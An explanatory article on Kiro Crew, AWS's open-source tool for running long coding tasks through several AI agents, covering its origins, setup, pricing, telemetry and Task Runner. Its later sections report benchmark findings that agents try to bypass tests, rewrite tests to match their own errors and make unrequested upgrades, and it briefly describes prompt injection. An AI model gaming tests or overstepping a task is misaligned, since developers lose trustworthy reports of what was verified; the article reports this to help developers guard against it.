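# Kiro Crew: Amazon's open-source tool for handing long software tasks to several AI agents

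## What Kiro Crew is and where it came from

Kiro Crew is an open-source workspace where software developers give long tasks to one or more AI agents, leave them running and come back to review the results. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released it on 4 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development*, 2026). It began inside Amazon as MeshClaw, a side project three developers wrote for their own use. Anyone may download and change the code, but at launch Kiro Crew needed Kiro CLI, AWS's proprietary command-line coding agent.

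The August version, 0.1.2, runs on the developer's own computer or a remote machine they control. A developer can write a task in a text file, hand it over with one command, and leave the software to split the task into steps, carry them out, test the results and retry what fails. According to Kiro's release notes, AWS designed these runs to last ten hours or more, with progress saved to disk so that a crash does not send the work back to the start. The notes give no test results for the ten-hour figure. The developer can also schedule recurring jobs, let an outside event such as an alert start a job, and follow the work from a web page, a terminal or a chat app such as Slack. AWS has changed the product every few weeks since August, and reached version 0.14.0 on 30 November 2026.

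### Agents, sessions and context

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it reports that the task is done. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools and instructions, runs the commands the model requests and returns the output to it. Kiro CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are all harnesses. For example, if a developer uses an agent to upgrade a library, which is shared code that a program depends on, the model requests the program's list of libraries and the harness opens the file. The model then writes a change, the harness saves it, runs the tests and returns any error messages, and the loop repeats.

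The model works only from its context, the text in front of it, which has a limited length. A session is one agent's conversation or job, with its own context. Two sessions on the same computer share information only if the developer or other software passes it between them. Long sessions can suffer from "context rot", the decline in a model's work as its context fills with material that no longer matters. Swaminathan and Ilinca recommend specialised agents partly to avoid this problem in *Kiro is generally available*, AWS's post on the full release of Kiro.

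In *Introducing Kiro autonomous agent*, Seaman gives the example of a company with 15 small services, each with its code in a separate repository. All of them use a library that needs an upgrade. A developer working by hand opens the first repository, changes the library's version, repairs whatever breaks, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change for colleagues to review. The developer then repeats this for the other 14 repositories, which can take days. An agent speeds up each round, but the developer still has to open the repository, give the instruction, check the changes, fix what the agent missed and open the pull request.

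A single agent in a single session starts to seem like the wrong tool when the work reaches a second repository. Closing the first session discarded its context, including the developer's corrections, so the developer has to explain the same things again. The agent also works on only one service at a time. When it finishes or needs an answer, it stops until the developer returns, so a long meeting can delay the work by an hour.

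Developers can work around this by keeping standing instructions in the repository (called steering files in Kiro) and opening several terminals at once, but they then have to do the coordination themselves. In the launch announcement on Kiro's blog, Crew's developers describe the person in that position as "the integration layer between your own tools". They mainly set out to hand this job over to software.

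With Kiro Crew, the developer would describe the upgrade once, in a main session that stays focused on the overall goal. That session can start subagents, each of which handles one or two services and reports back. Each subagent has its own context, so error messages from one service do not crowd out the details of another, and several can work at the same time. If the developer corrects the error handling in the first pull request, Crew can store the correction as a lesson and apply it in later sessions. Checkpoints and automatic retries keep the job running overnight. All of these features appear in the launch announcement, but the 15-service job is an illustration, and Seaman gives no timings for it.

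Someone still has to review 15 pull requests, one for each service. The agents can also repeat a wrong guess about the library in every repository before anyone has looked at the first one. A developer working by hand would probably have noticed the mistake by the second repository.

### Kiro before Crew

AWS released a preview of Kiro on 14 July 2025, the date of SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro* (2025). Kiro was then a code editor with a built-in agent, and its main idea was the spec, a written plan that the agent draws up before it writes code. In *Introducing Kiro*, Swaminathan and Singh use the example of an online craft shop that wants customer reviews. Kiro turns a one-line request into a list of requirements, each with conditions that the finished feature must meet. It then studies the existing code, writes a technical design, and turns the design into a list of tasks ordered by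 their dependencies. The developer starts the tasks one by one and inspects the changes. The editor also had hooks, which run an agent in the background whenever the developer saves, creates or deletes a file.

Crew has counterparts to both features. A written spec can start a run that lasts many hours, and an event can start an agent. In 2025, though, the developer still sat at the editor while using the original features.

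The general release followed on 17 November 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025) and brought Kiro CLI, which runs the same agent in a terminal window. Kiro CLI made Crew possible because another program can start and direct a command-line agent. Crew does this through the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), an open standard that lets an application send work to a coding agent and receive its messages and tool requests.

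Two weeks later, on 2 December 2025 by the dates on Kiro's blog, AWS announced a product that sounds much like Crew. The Kiro autonomous agent works in AWS's cloud on up to ten tasks at once. For each task, it sets up a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), copies in the repositories and breaks the work into parts. One subagent does research and planning, another writes code, and a third checks the output before the work moves on. The developer then gets pull requests. Seaman presents the agent as the answer to the 15-service problem, with the developer writing one description and getting 15 tested pull requests.

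The autonomous agent was briefly a separate product. On 18 May 2026 AWS previewed Kiro Web, a version of Kiro that runs in the browser and lets users turn autonomy on or off. According to Seaman (2026) in *Introducing Kiro Web*, customer feedback had shown that autonomy belonged in the core product.

The difference between Crew and autonomous mode is less sharp than SiliconANGLE suggests. It says autonomous mode handles individual tasks within a single session, whereas Crew keeps a memory across sessions, runs scheduled work and directs several specialised agents. But Seaman describes the cloud agent as also carrying feedback from one task to the next and using specialised subagents. In Kiro's *Agentic engineering in the cloud*, AWS announced the general release of cloud sessions that continue after the developer disconnects.

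The firmer difference is where the work happens. Kiro Web creates a new cloud sandbox for each session and destroys it afterwards. Crew runs locally or on the user's own remote hardware, a distinction that Real Python's *Kiro* also draws, and it keeps conversations, memory and files on the user's disk. A developer whose tests depend on software already installed on an office machine may choose Crew for this reason. But an agent's mistake can affect a machine somebody needs, whereas Kiro Web would have discarded the sandbox. Crew's users can also read and change its source code.

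In *Which Kiro app should I pick?*, Re Ferre lists five forms of Kiro that AWS now offers (the editor, the command line, the web app, a mobile app and Crew) and advises developers to choose among them for each job.

### OpenClaw and MeshClaw

MeshClaw was modeled on OpenClaw, a project from outside Amazon. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger built it as a weekend project in November 2025 to reach an AI agent through WhatsApp. He renamed it several times, once after Anthropic's lawyers objected to "Clawd", and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. By then the project had more than 100,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in one week, according to OpenClaw's own announcement.

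OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. It is a general assistant that can answer questions, install software and work with the user's files. Early users called it "AI with hands", according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. That kind of access is a worry on a company computer. Steinberger warned that nobody in the industry had solved prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message so that the agent will follow them. In February 2026 he joined OpenAI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the project would move to a foundation with OpenAI's continued support, Fortune (2026) reported.

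In November 2025 Amazon told its engineers that it did not plan to support any more AI development tools from outside firms, according to an internal memo described in Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Teams also needed formal approval to use Claude Code on production code, the code that customers depend on, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions*. Engineers complained that the rules slowed them down.

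Three Amazon developers built MeshClaw in this setting. InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* names them as Bolin Chen and Zezhen Xu, both senior software engineers at Amazon, and Zejiang (Joe) Guo, a principal engineer at AWS. They wanted to start a task, walk away and return to something worth reviewing, and to run several tasks at once without watching each one. They credit OpenClaw as an inspiration, but they needed a tool that met Amazon's security requirements for internal development. Kiro was already their usual coding tool, so they built on Kiro CLI. They write that what they wanted "wasn't available internally", but they do not cite the restrictions on outside tools as a reason.

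The Stack describes Kiro Crew as an enterprise-safe version of OpenClaw. It was meant to be safe, and the announcement lists blocked commands, protected files and a signed log of every action. But in version 0.1.2 users had to switch on the operating-system sandbox themselves, so a fresh installation was less safe than that description suggests.

Other Amazon staff began using MeshClaw, and when it lacked something they needed for their work, they wrote the missing piece, which then stayed in for everyone. Chen, Guo and Xu think this explains the tool's growth better than its architecture does. By the August release, AWS counted more than 39,000 users inside Amazon, gained in under six months, so the growth began no earlier than February, just after OpenClaw's surge in popularity. In The Stack, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said these users had reduced the drudgery of on-call shifts,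 investigated incidents that involved several repositories, and had a morning briefing ready before anyone logged on.

Amazon's management drove part of the spread. In May 2026, Retail Systems' *Amazon employees ‘inflate AI usage’ numbers with unnecessary tasks* cited a Financial Times report that Amazon had begun rolling out MeshClaw more widely in the preceding weeks, when it wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week. Some staff ran unnecessary tasks to raise their usage figures, which Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, attributes to the incentives.

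### Why AWS opened the source

Chen, Guo and Xu say they released Kiro Crew mainly because of the internal contributions. Hundreds of colleagues had improved the tool by fixing their own small problems, and they thought outside developers might do the same. They also argue that people who give a program access to their code and tools should be able to read it, check its safeguards and change it, even for a tweak that only one person wants. Because the field moves quickly, they preferred to release a tool they already found useful and let it evolve as developers used it.

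Reporters have focused more on AWS's position in the market. LeMagIT's *Harnais IA* (2026), a French report of 2 December on Kiro's turn towards collaboration, says AWS wants to prove that its harness is at least as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi* describes Kiro as far behind OpenAI and Anthropic in AI coding, and reports that about half a year after the memo, Amazon gave in to employees who were asking for rival tools such as Codex. Neither article shows that AWS published Crew's code because of competition, but a free tool that is popular within Amazon is a plausible way to win back developers' attention.

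Analysts cited in Open Source For You's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew For Autonomous AI Engineering Teams* expect the tool to appeal to teams that run and maintain software systems, for work such as dependency upgrades and incident investigations. The article also notes that companies can host Crew themselves and keep source code and credentials within their own infrastructure, which could attract customers who would never send them to a cloud sandbox.

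At launch, Kiro Crew depended on Kiro CLI, so a company that preferred another coding agent might have had to write its own connector. Because Crew is free but relies on Kiro CLI, it could bring new users to Kiro's paid plans. However, Chen, Guo and Xu promised to accept integrations with other companies' coding tools, including ones that don't serve Kiro's product strategy.

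## Installing it and choosing what runs underneath

Kiro Crew sits between the interface where a developer types and the coding agent that does the work. Kiro's README (the introductory file in its code repository) of 9 August 2026 describes three layers: a surface, the Gateway and the agent sessions. The surface can be the desktop app, a browser page, a terminal or a chat app such as Slack. The Gateway is a long-running process that starts the agents and holds sessions, memory, schedules and permissions. Installing Crew mostly means deciding where to run the Gateway and which agent harness it should start.

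### How a request travels

Suppose the developer with the 15 services has gone home and asks in a Slack thread why the library upgrade failed in the payments service. Crew opens the connection to Slack itself, so the machine doesn't have to accept connections from the internet. The Gateway passes the message to the session for that thread. If the thread is new, the Gateway starts a session and adds stored preferences, lessons and recent project history to the session's context.

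The session sends the prompt to the harness over ACP. With Kiro CLI, the Gateway runs the command `kiro-cli acp`, which exchanges structured text messages with another program on the same machine. Crew uses this command the way a code editor would. AWS added it so that editors such as Zed could use Kiro as their agent, according to Kiro's *ACP Integration, Help Agent, and Tool Improvements*.

When the model requests the test log, the Gateway applies its rules and may prompt the developer for approval in the Slack thread. The answer appears in the same thread, and the next morning the developer can open the conversation in the browser.

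A second standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to outside tools and data, such as a ticket system, while ACP connects Crew to the agent. Crew comes with two MCP servers (programs that offer tools through MCP) that let an agent start a subagent, store a lesson, send a message or schedule a job. Crew can also find the MCP servers that a developer has already set up for Kiro.

Several sessions can share one running copy of the harness. In the README, Kiro calls a session "a logical isolation boundary, not necessarily one OS process". The boundary keeps conversations from mixing, but two agents can still change the same file.

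### What leaves the machine

Kiro promises in its launch notes that conversations, memory and files stay on the user's disk. That is accurate about storage, but it could mislead someone deciding whether to give Crew access to confidential code. When an agent reads a source file, the harness sends the relevant text to the model provider with the next request. A question asked in Slack also passes through Slack's servers.

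Crew can search saved conversations and memory by meaning without an outside service. It downloads a model of about 610 MB for this and runs it locally, according to Kiro's *Installation* (October 2026).

With Kiro's own harness, where a request goes depends on the model and the account. According to Kiro's current model list, individual subscribers use a US endpoint, while companies with a profile in Frankfurt can keep requests to most Claude models within the EU. AWS may process requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in commercial regions anywhere in the world. For Claude Fable 5.1, which only enterprise customers can use, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and its staff may read what the automatic checks flag.

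Auto, Kiro's automatic model selector, can choose models that an administrator has left off the approved list, according to Kiro's *Available models*. The administrator has to block Auto to enforce the list.

### Laptop, container or server

The desktop app is the easiest way to start. By October 2026 it ran on macOS, Windows and Linux and included both the Gateway and a tested copy of Kiro CLI, so a new user only had to install it and sign in. In August, Windows users had to build Crew from source. Version 0.4.0 added a signed Windows installer that updates itself, as described in Kiro's *First-Class Windows and Linux, a Secrets Vault, and a Code-Editing Dashboard*.

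On a laptop, the agents can use the repositories, test tools and logins the developer has already set up, but work stops when the laptop sleeps. The command `kirocrew service install` makes the Gateway restart after a crash or a reboot, but it can't keep a closed laptop awake.

Crew can also run in a Docker container, a package that holds a program and everything it depends on. Kiro's *Running 24/7* recommends this mainly for a chat bot on a server with no desktop. Crew's data is kept in a separate storage volume, so the user can upgrade by replacing the container. Each version tag always refers to the same build, so a team can use one tag to get identical installations.

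Starting a container for the first time takes more care. The user has to sign in to Kiro CLI inside the container, then create a login link for the browser page and open it within minutes. Crew also tests whether its sandbox works there. If the test fails, the page loads and the chat bots connect, but the agents can't run any commands until the user explicitly allows them to run without the sandbox. A user who doesn't know about this test could easily think the installation is broken.

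A remote Linux server is better for work that has to continue overnight. In its August guide, AWS asks for at least 10 GB of memory and calls 16 GB comfortable. Two virtual processors are enough for one user, though more help when subagents run in parallel. AWS warns against exposing the browser page to the internet. It recommends connecting the developer's browser to the server through an SSH tunnel, which encrypts the connection.

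When a developer connects the desktop app to a remote Gateway, the agents can't see files on the laptop, because the Gateway, the agents and their data all have to be on the same machine. The repositories and test tools have to be on the server too. AWS supplies a script that copies the crew's existing memory, lessons, skills and schedules there.

Anyone who installs Crew without the desktop app should run `kirocrew setup` and then `kirocrew doctor`, which checks the harness, sign-in, settings and MCP servers. `kirocrew doctor` is also the first thing to try when something stops working.

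### Stable, insider or nightly

AWS publishes Crew through three release channels. Nightly is an untested daily build of the latest code for AWS's own developers and outside contributors. Insider users get release candidates days or weeks early but have to put up with new bugs. Once an insider build has been in use long enough, AWS promotes it to stable, the default channel.

Stable is the better choice for most people. Nightly installs as a separate app, but it uses the same data folder as stable unless the user changes a setting, so a bug in nightly could damage the memory and schedules that stable relies on.

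Even users of the stable release have to keep up with changes. Version 0.13.0, from November 2026, renamed features, moved settings and changed defaults. An older installation can also keep defaults that AWS has since replaced, which the command `kirocrew config defaults` lists. A team that has tested one version can install that exact version and upgrade when the team is ready.

Organisations have a fourth option, Kiro Crew LTS, which AWS introduced in November 2026. It requires a company sign-in, keeps preview features off and lets administrators set rules for every user. According to Kiro's *Changelog*, it is available only to organisations that have a Kiro profile in AWS's Northern Virginia region and use Enterprise Management, a policy service itself in preview.

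### Kiro CLI or another harness

Crew depended on Kiro CLI at first, but by 25 September, Kiro's list of features included a preview that could start new sessions on Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Pi or goose. By 20 October, according to Kiro's *Configuration*, the main settings had an Agent Harness page for choosing what new sessions run on.

Kiro's *One agent, every surface* describes how AWS built three harnesses for its editor, command line and web app, each in a different programming language, and then merged them into one. Since version 0.11.0, new Crew sessions have run on this merged harness, called Kiro Agent, unless the user has chosen another.

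In version 0.13.0, Crew's Bots, which are named agents that look after one continuing area of work, could each have their own harness, and this option was no longer a preview. But when a main chat started other chats to do parts of a job, running those on Claude Code or Codex was still a preview feature, off by default. A developer who wants Kiro to plan a job and Codex to carry it out has to turn that feature on first.

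Kiro's own harness is the safer choice for a first installation. AWS tests it with Crew, and it reads the steering files, skills and custom agents that a Kiro user already has. Another harness makes more sense for a team that has spent months writing instructions for Claude Code or already pays for it. It is safer for such a team to try a small job before giving Crew a long one, since people have used Crew with other harnesses for only a few months.

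### What "open source" covers

Crew's code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, even in a commercial product, as long as they keep the required notices. A company can inspect the Gateway, fix a bug without waiting for AWS, or maintain its own version if it dislikes where AWS takes the project.

A steering committee with publicly named members runs the project. Anyone can propose a change as a pull request, and the committee discusses and records its decisions in the repository. Outside developers can read and dispute those decisions, but they had no vote at launch, when the maintainers were all Kiro and AWS engineers. Kiro said the group of maintainers could grow to include trusted outsiders.

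AWS also promised that its engineers would respond to every issue and pull request, which may be hard to keep up. Kiro's *Keep work moving* includes a demonstration of a Bot that shows 1,468 open issues in Crew's repository, 316 of them from the previous seven days.

The same product page advertises Crew as "fully open source" with "no proprietary black boxes", but further down says that it runs on the proprietary Kiro CLI. The open-source claim is fair for the Gateway and the surfaces, but not for the standard harness or the models. A developer can therefore read how Crew checks a command, but not how Kiro CLI builds the request that led to it. A determined user could replace most of the closed parts with an open-weight model and either OpenCode or goose, which are both open source.

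Kiro's subscription terms allow Crew by name but forbid using a subscription through outside automation tools such as OpenClaw. The licence plainly permits a heavily modified copy of Crew, but under these terms AWS might not let that copy use a Kiro subscription.

### What an overnight task might cost

Crew itself is free, and the cost comes from the models. Kiro charges for them in credits, a measure of how much work the agent does in response to a prompt. The plans in Kiro's *Pricing*, as of October 2026, were:

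| Plan | Price per month | Credits per month |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 50 |
| Pro | $20 | 1,000 |
| Pro+ | $40 | 2,000 |
| Pro Max | $100 | 5,000 |
| Power | $200 | 10,000 |

Every paid plan costs 2 cents per credit if the developer uses all the plan's credits before they expire at the end of the month. Extra credits cost 4 cents each. Larger plans therefore don't lower the price per credit, but they are cheaper than regularly buying extra credits.

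It is hard to predict how many credits a long task will use. AWS's guidance is only that a simple prompt can cost less than one credit and that a complex one, such as carrying out a task from a spec, typically costs more than one. For a rough estimate, suppose a job has 30 steps and each step needs three prompts: one to write the code, one to review it and one to fix what the review found. If each of those 90 prompts costs two credits on Auto, the job uses 180 credits. Other models cost more or less than Auto, at the rates in the current model list:

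| Model | Rate compared with Auto | Credits for the job | Cost with plan credits | Cost with extra credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 0.05 | 9 | $0.18 | $0.36 |
| Auto | 1 | 180 | $3.60 | $7.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.3 | 234 | $4.68 | $9.36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 360 | $7.20 | $14.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.4 | 792 | $15.84 | $31.68 |

The figure of two credits per prompt is a guess, and the total depends heavily on it. At ten credits per prompt, the same job on Auto would use 900 credits, nearly a month's worth on the Pro plan. The table also assumes that every model needs the same number of prompts, but a cheap model that keeps failing the tests may need many more. Long contexts can also raise the price. Kiro doubles the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process.

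A short trial will give a better figure than this estimate. The developer can note the credit balance on Kiro's subscription page, run three typical steps, wait at least five minutes for the page to update, and multiply the difference by ten. Since 1 November 2026, a first upgrade from the free plan has included 500 trial credits and the rest of that month on Pro for free, according to Kiro's *Billing*. That should cover the trial and probably a full night.

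Crew's default limits also restrict the cost somewhat. In October, a chat turn could last up to four hours, and a subagent could run for up to three hours or make up to 1,000 tool calls. Unattended plans stopped after two hours, so running one all night requires raising that limit. These settings limit time and activity rather than credits, and several agents working at once can still use many credits. Scheduled jobs that only run a script use no credits because they don't call a model.

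### Usage data

In August, Crew sent AWS a report once a day unless the user turned reporting off. The report had five fields: a random number identifying the installation, the Crew version, the Python version, the method of installation, and whether this was the first run. AWS had previously collected four more, including the operating system and processor type, but dropped them because together they made a single installation easier to pick out. Crew also sent a notice when a user installed or updated an app from AWS's official catalogue. According to the README, neither message contained prompts, code, file names or user names.

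Version 0.13.0 widened this considerably and by default sends Kiro what the release notes call "a reviewed list of product metrics". The details are in a collapsed part of the Privacy settings. People who had already opted out stay opted out. The default now applies to those who had never changed the setting, so they should check it after upgrading.

The simplest way to stop the reports is the switch under Settings → Privacy. On a server, the user can set `telemetry.enabled` to `false` in Crew's configuration, or set `KIROCREW_TELEMETRY=0` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` in the environment before starting the Gateway. Older instructions can be misleading because in October `telemetry.enabled` only controlled performance measurements that stayed on the user's machine. None of these settings affects the prompts and code that the harness sends to a model.

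## Handing over one long task

Kiro Crew's Task Runner handles jobs that are too long for one chat, working from a specification, or spec, that the developer writes. Kiro recommends it for bounded projects with explicit steps and tests. Upgrading a library in the payments service would qualify, but making the service "more reliable" would not, because no test could show when the work was finished.

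### From spec to checked code

The developer starts a run with `kirocrew run TASK.md`, from the web page or by asking in a chat. Kiro described what happens next in documentation updated on 25 September 2026. A language model reads the spec and divides the job into steps, noting which ones depend on others. Crew then creates a separate branch in Git, the system that records changes to the code, and gives the run its own folder, so the developer's working copy stays as it was. Each step follows the same course:

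1. Crew opens a fresh session and gives it the spec, stored preferences and lessons, and a summary of the changes so far.
2. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code. It may start subagents for parts of the step.
3. Crew runs the tests.
4. If they pass, Crew commits the change, which saves it in the branch's history.
5. A reviewer in another session reads the committed change itself, rather than the first agent's account of it.
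6. If the reviewer rejects the change, Crew removes the commit and tries the step again.

Steps that don't depend on each other run in batches of three. They seem to share the run's branch, so a developer who wants each commit to hold one step's work should write the steps as a sequence.

Fresh sessions have an advantage over one very long conversation because language models make more mistakes when earlier mistakes are in their context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this effect self-conditioning. The researchers read through failed agent runs and estimated that something similar lay behind about 20% of failures on one set of tasks, 33% on another and 48% on a third, though they warn that judging single steps in such runs is subjective. A new session clears only the conversation, so if step 2 left a wrong assumption in a file, the agent in step 3 will read it there.

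If the review session fails with an error, Crew counts the review as passed so that the run can continue. A step marked as passed may therefore not have been reviewed.

### Retries, time limits and crashes

These were the standard limits in September 2026:

| What Crew limits | Setting |
|---|---|
| Retries after failed tests or a failed review | 3 per step |
| Restarts after the agent's process crashes | 2 per step |
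| New plans when a step has used up its retries | 2 per run |
| Steps in a run, including those a new plan adds | 50 |
| Time for the test command | 90 minutes |
| Time without activity | Warning after 60 minutes, new session after 2 hours |

Crew also marks a step as failed when the same error occurs three times. If the second new plan fails too, the run ends.

Crew saves the state of the run to disk before each step begins. After a Gateway restart, a run that uses Git continues automatically, restarting the interrupted step without repeating the finished ones. A run without Git reopens as paused, with a warning that the interrupted step may already have changed something elsewhere. The developer has to check for such changes before resuming. The `--fresh` option ignores the saved progress and starts from the first step.

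If Crew can't set up Git, it continues without it, presumably leaving no commit to undo and no recorded change for the reviewer to read. Checking early in a run that the branch exists would reveal this problem. Even with Git, undoing a commit restores only files, not a database that a step has altered. Kiro recommends marking deployments, deletions and similar steps with `force_approval: true`, which makes the run wait for a person's approval even when Crew approves everything else automatically.

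By default, the run also stops whenever an agent needs permission to use a tool. A developer who wants to leave it running overnight has to turn on automatic approval for that run. The approval renews itself while the agents are working, up to 24 hours, and lapses if the run is idle.

### Writing a spec

Crew accepts any Markdown file, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. The spec below is an invented example for the payments service. Its `make replay` command sends recorded customer requests to the service and compares the responses with the old version's.

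```
Goal
Move the payments service from http-client 2.8 to 3.1.
Customers and other services must see no difference.

The agents must keep the 3-second timeout on calls to the bank. They must not upgrade any other library, or edit, skip or delete existing tests or recorded answers.

The agents first run `make test` and `make replay` on version 2.8 and save the results. They then upgrade the refund code, leaving the rest on 2.8. Next they upgrade the invoice code, in a step marked `force_approval: true`. They upgrade the remaining modules one per step, and finally remove version 2.8.

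Acceptance tests, after every step
- `make test` passes and runs at least as many tests as in step 1.
- `make replay` gives the recorded answer to all 400 requests,
  including 20 in which the bank responds too late.
- After step 5, no file uses version 2.8.

Stop and report
- if any test fails in step 1
- if the same recorded answer is still wrong after two attempts
- before pushing, merging or deploying anything
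```

Step 1 is there because a test that already fails on the old version can't show whether the upgrade broke anything. The recorded answers come from the old service, so they don't depend on how the agent understands the new library. The rule about existing tests prevents the agent from changing a test to make it pass, which is the quickest way to get rid of a failure.

The approval mark on step 3 pauses the run after the agent changes the refund code. The developer can start the run in the afternoon, review that first change before going home, and let the agent work on the other modules overnight. If the agent has misunderstood the new timeout setting, the mistake is in one module instead of twelve. Crew enforces the approval mark and its own retry limits, but the lines under "Stop and report" are only text that the model might not follow.

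The Task Runner would also accept a vague request, such as "Upgrade payments to the new http-client and make sure everything works." This doesn't define "works", so the model would most likely take it to mean that the existing tests pass. If those tests use a stand-in for the bank that always replies immediately, they will pass even if the new library waits 30 seconds for a reply. In the morning, the developer would see every step marked as passed and wouldn't learn about the timeout until customers reported it.

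The agent might also change things nobody mentioned. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of long coding jobs, describes a migration in which an agent running on GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library called Guice without being asked, which changed how the application routed two web requests. Another agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and reversed it.

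Some instructions should tell the agent what not to attempt. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a dataset migration in which some changes required a judgement about how a team used its data. Spotify told its agent to leave those fields alone and add a comment linking to the guide for human engineers.

Crew's Refine button rewrites a rough idea as a spec with a goal, requirements and acceptance criteria. Refine makes a single request to the model without opening the repository or asking questions, so it can't find the `make replay` command. Kiro's regular spec feature is a better starting point for a rough idea. It first scans the project and asks two to four questions, according to Kiro's *Specs just got faster (and smarter)*. Crew has had an optional Spec Builder app since version 0.2.0, announced in Kiro's *Persistent Browser Mode, Eight New Apps, and Windows Support*.

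### Small errors over twenty steps

Suppose a job has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. (All the figures in this example are illustrative, not measurements of Crew.)

Now suppose that when a step fails its tests, Crew retries it once, again with a 95% chance of success. If the tests catch every failure, a step goes wrong only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The whole job then succeeds about 95% of the time.

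If the tests catch only 80% of failures, some wrong steps pass and are never retried. Each step then has a 98.8% chance of ending up right (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95), and the chance that all 20 steps are right is about 79%.

| Share of failures the tests catch | Whole job right, one retry per step | Whole job right, unlimited retries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% |
| 80% | 79% | 81% |
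| All | 95% | 100% |

Crew retries a step only when it detects a failure, so allowing more retries hardly helps if the tests miss failures. Improving the tests before a long run is a better use of a developer's time than raising the retry limit.

Making each step more reliable also helps a great deal. Without retries, a job is more likely than not to succeed with up to 13 steps if each step has a 95% chance of success, and with up to 68 steps if each has a 99% chance. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) makes the same point and recommends cutting work into the smallest possible pieces. But it treats finding a good division as an open question and assumes that somebody has already supplied the list of steps, which Crew's model has to write itself.

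### How often agents finish long jobs

Kiro's September documentation repeats the ten-hour design goal but reports no run of that length. The launch post gives only a general example of a migration that continues while the developer sleeps. The best evidence comes from two studies that tested other harnesses, not Crew.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 jobs, such as rewriting a Java program in Rust or building a working copy of Slack. Each job had a time limit of between two and ten hours and would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Each of 13 combinations of harness and model attempted every job five times, for 1,300 runs in all, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

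Zeng and colleagues tested newer models in November on work closer to what the Task Runner does. Their 69 jobs each have 5 to 15 steps, and each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. One job moves a web application through successive versions of Rails, a widely used framework. Hidden tests check every step, and a job counts as solved only if all its steps pass. Nine models tried each job four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but solved only 18.5% of the jobs. On the 13 migration jobs, it solved 19.2%.

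Opus 5.5 did far better than it would have if steps failed independently, because failures come in clusters. With independent failures, a model that passes 56.8% of steps would complete an eight-step job about 1% of the time. Across all nine models, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a step that had passed, and 14.1% of the time after one that had failed. Some of this gap must come from some jobs being harder than others. To separate that from the effect of the earlier failure itself, someone would have to start every step from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues leave for future work.

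The benchmark's 18.5% is a poor forecast for Crew. Its steps are very large, with two to four hours allowed for each, and the agents never learned whether the hidden tests had passed. Crew can retry a failed step before building on it. But it can do so only if the failure is detected, and few companies have tests as thorough as the benchmark's.

Narrower migrations can go much better. Wix reports that service owners merged 88% of its agent's migration pull requests unchanged, and credits the work people put into the instructions. The figure is Wix's own, and an owner can approve a change that later turns out to be faulty.

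Kiro's developers were once wary of unattended runs. For its first six months, the Kiro editor had no button to run every task in a spec, although users kept asking for one. Ding and Swaminathan explain in *Run all tasks* that in internal tests the agent sometimes worked well alone and sometimes left users spending too long finding out where it had gone wrong. AWS announced the button on Kiro's blog on 16 January 2026, after adding more checks, including property-based testing, which tries the code on many different inputs. Even then, Ding and Swaminathan recommended the button for smaller features. AWS released Crew, with its ten-hour design goal, less than seven months later.

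### How runs go wrong

Most often, the agent checks its work too weakly. Desai and colleagues had a model classify 526 failed runs, and in 524 of them the model found weak checking that may have let the fault through. In one of Zeng and colleagues' jobs, the agent had to write software that lays out web pages. The software passed every test the agent could see but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only two of the visible tests covered the layout of these elements, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

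Tests that the agent writes itself are a poor remedy, since they rely on its own understanding of the task. One agent reversed the order of two values in an email command to match a test it had written, although the official standard in its folder gave the correct order. Kiro's *Maximize agent time, minimize your involvement* suggests asking an agent to write a feature, write the tests and reach 90% coverage, but coverage measures how much of the code the tests run, not whether the expected answers are right. The successful agents in Zeng and colleagues' study more often compared their work with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program.

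Many of the data repositories Spotify wanted to migrate had hardly any tests, so its agent lacked its main way of checking its work. In a repository like that, the Task Runner should first record how the software behaves now, and a person should read the recordings before the migration starts.

Agents also try to get around tests. Desai and colleagues found at least one such attempt in 13.8% of their runs, and in 10.2% the agent handed in work that contained a clear bypass. The rate ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. None of the bypasses they found earned a pass, because they had built their tests to withstand cheating. In an ordinary repository, the tests sit next to the code the agent is editing, so any change to a test file during a migration deserves a close look.

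Crew's reviewer should catch some of the failures that the tests miss. In the 20-step example, where the tests catch 80% of failures, a reviewer that catches half of the rest raises the chance of success from 79% to about 86%. But the reviewer's separate session may still run on the same model, so it could misread an ambiguous sentence in the spec the same way and miss the resulting error.

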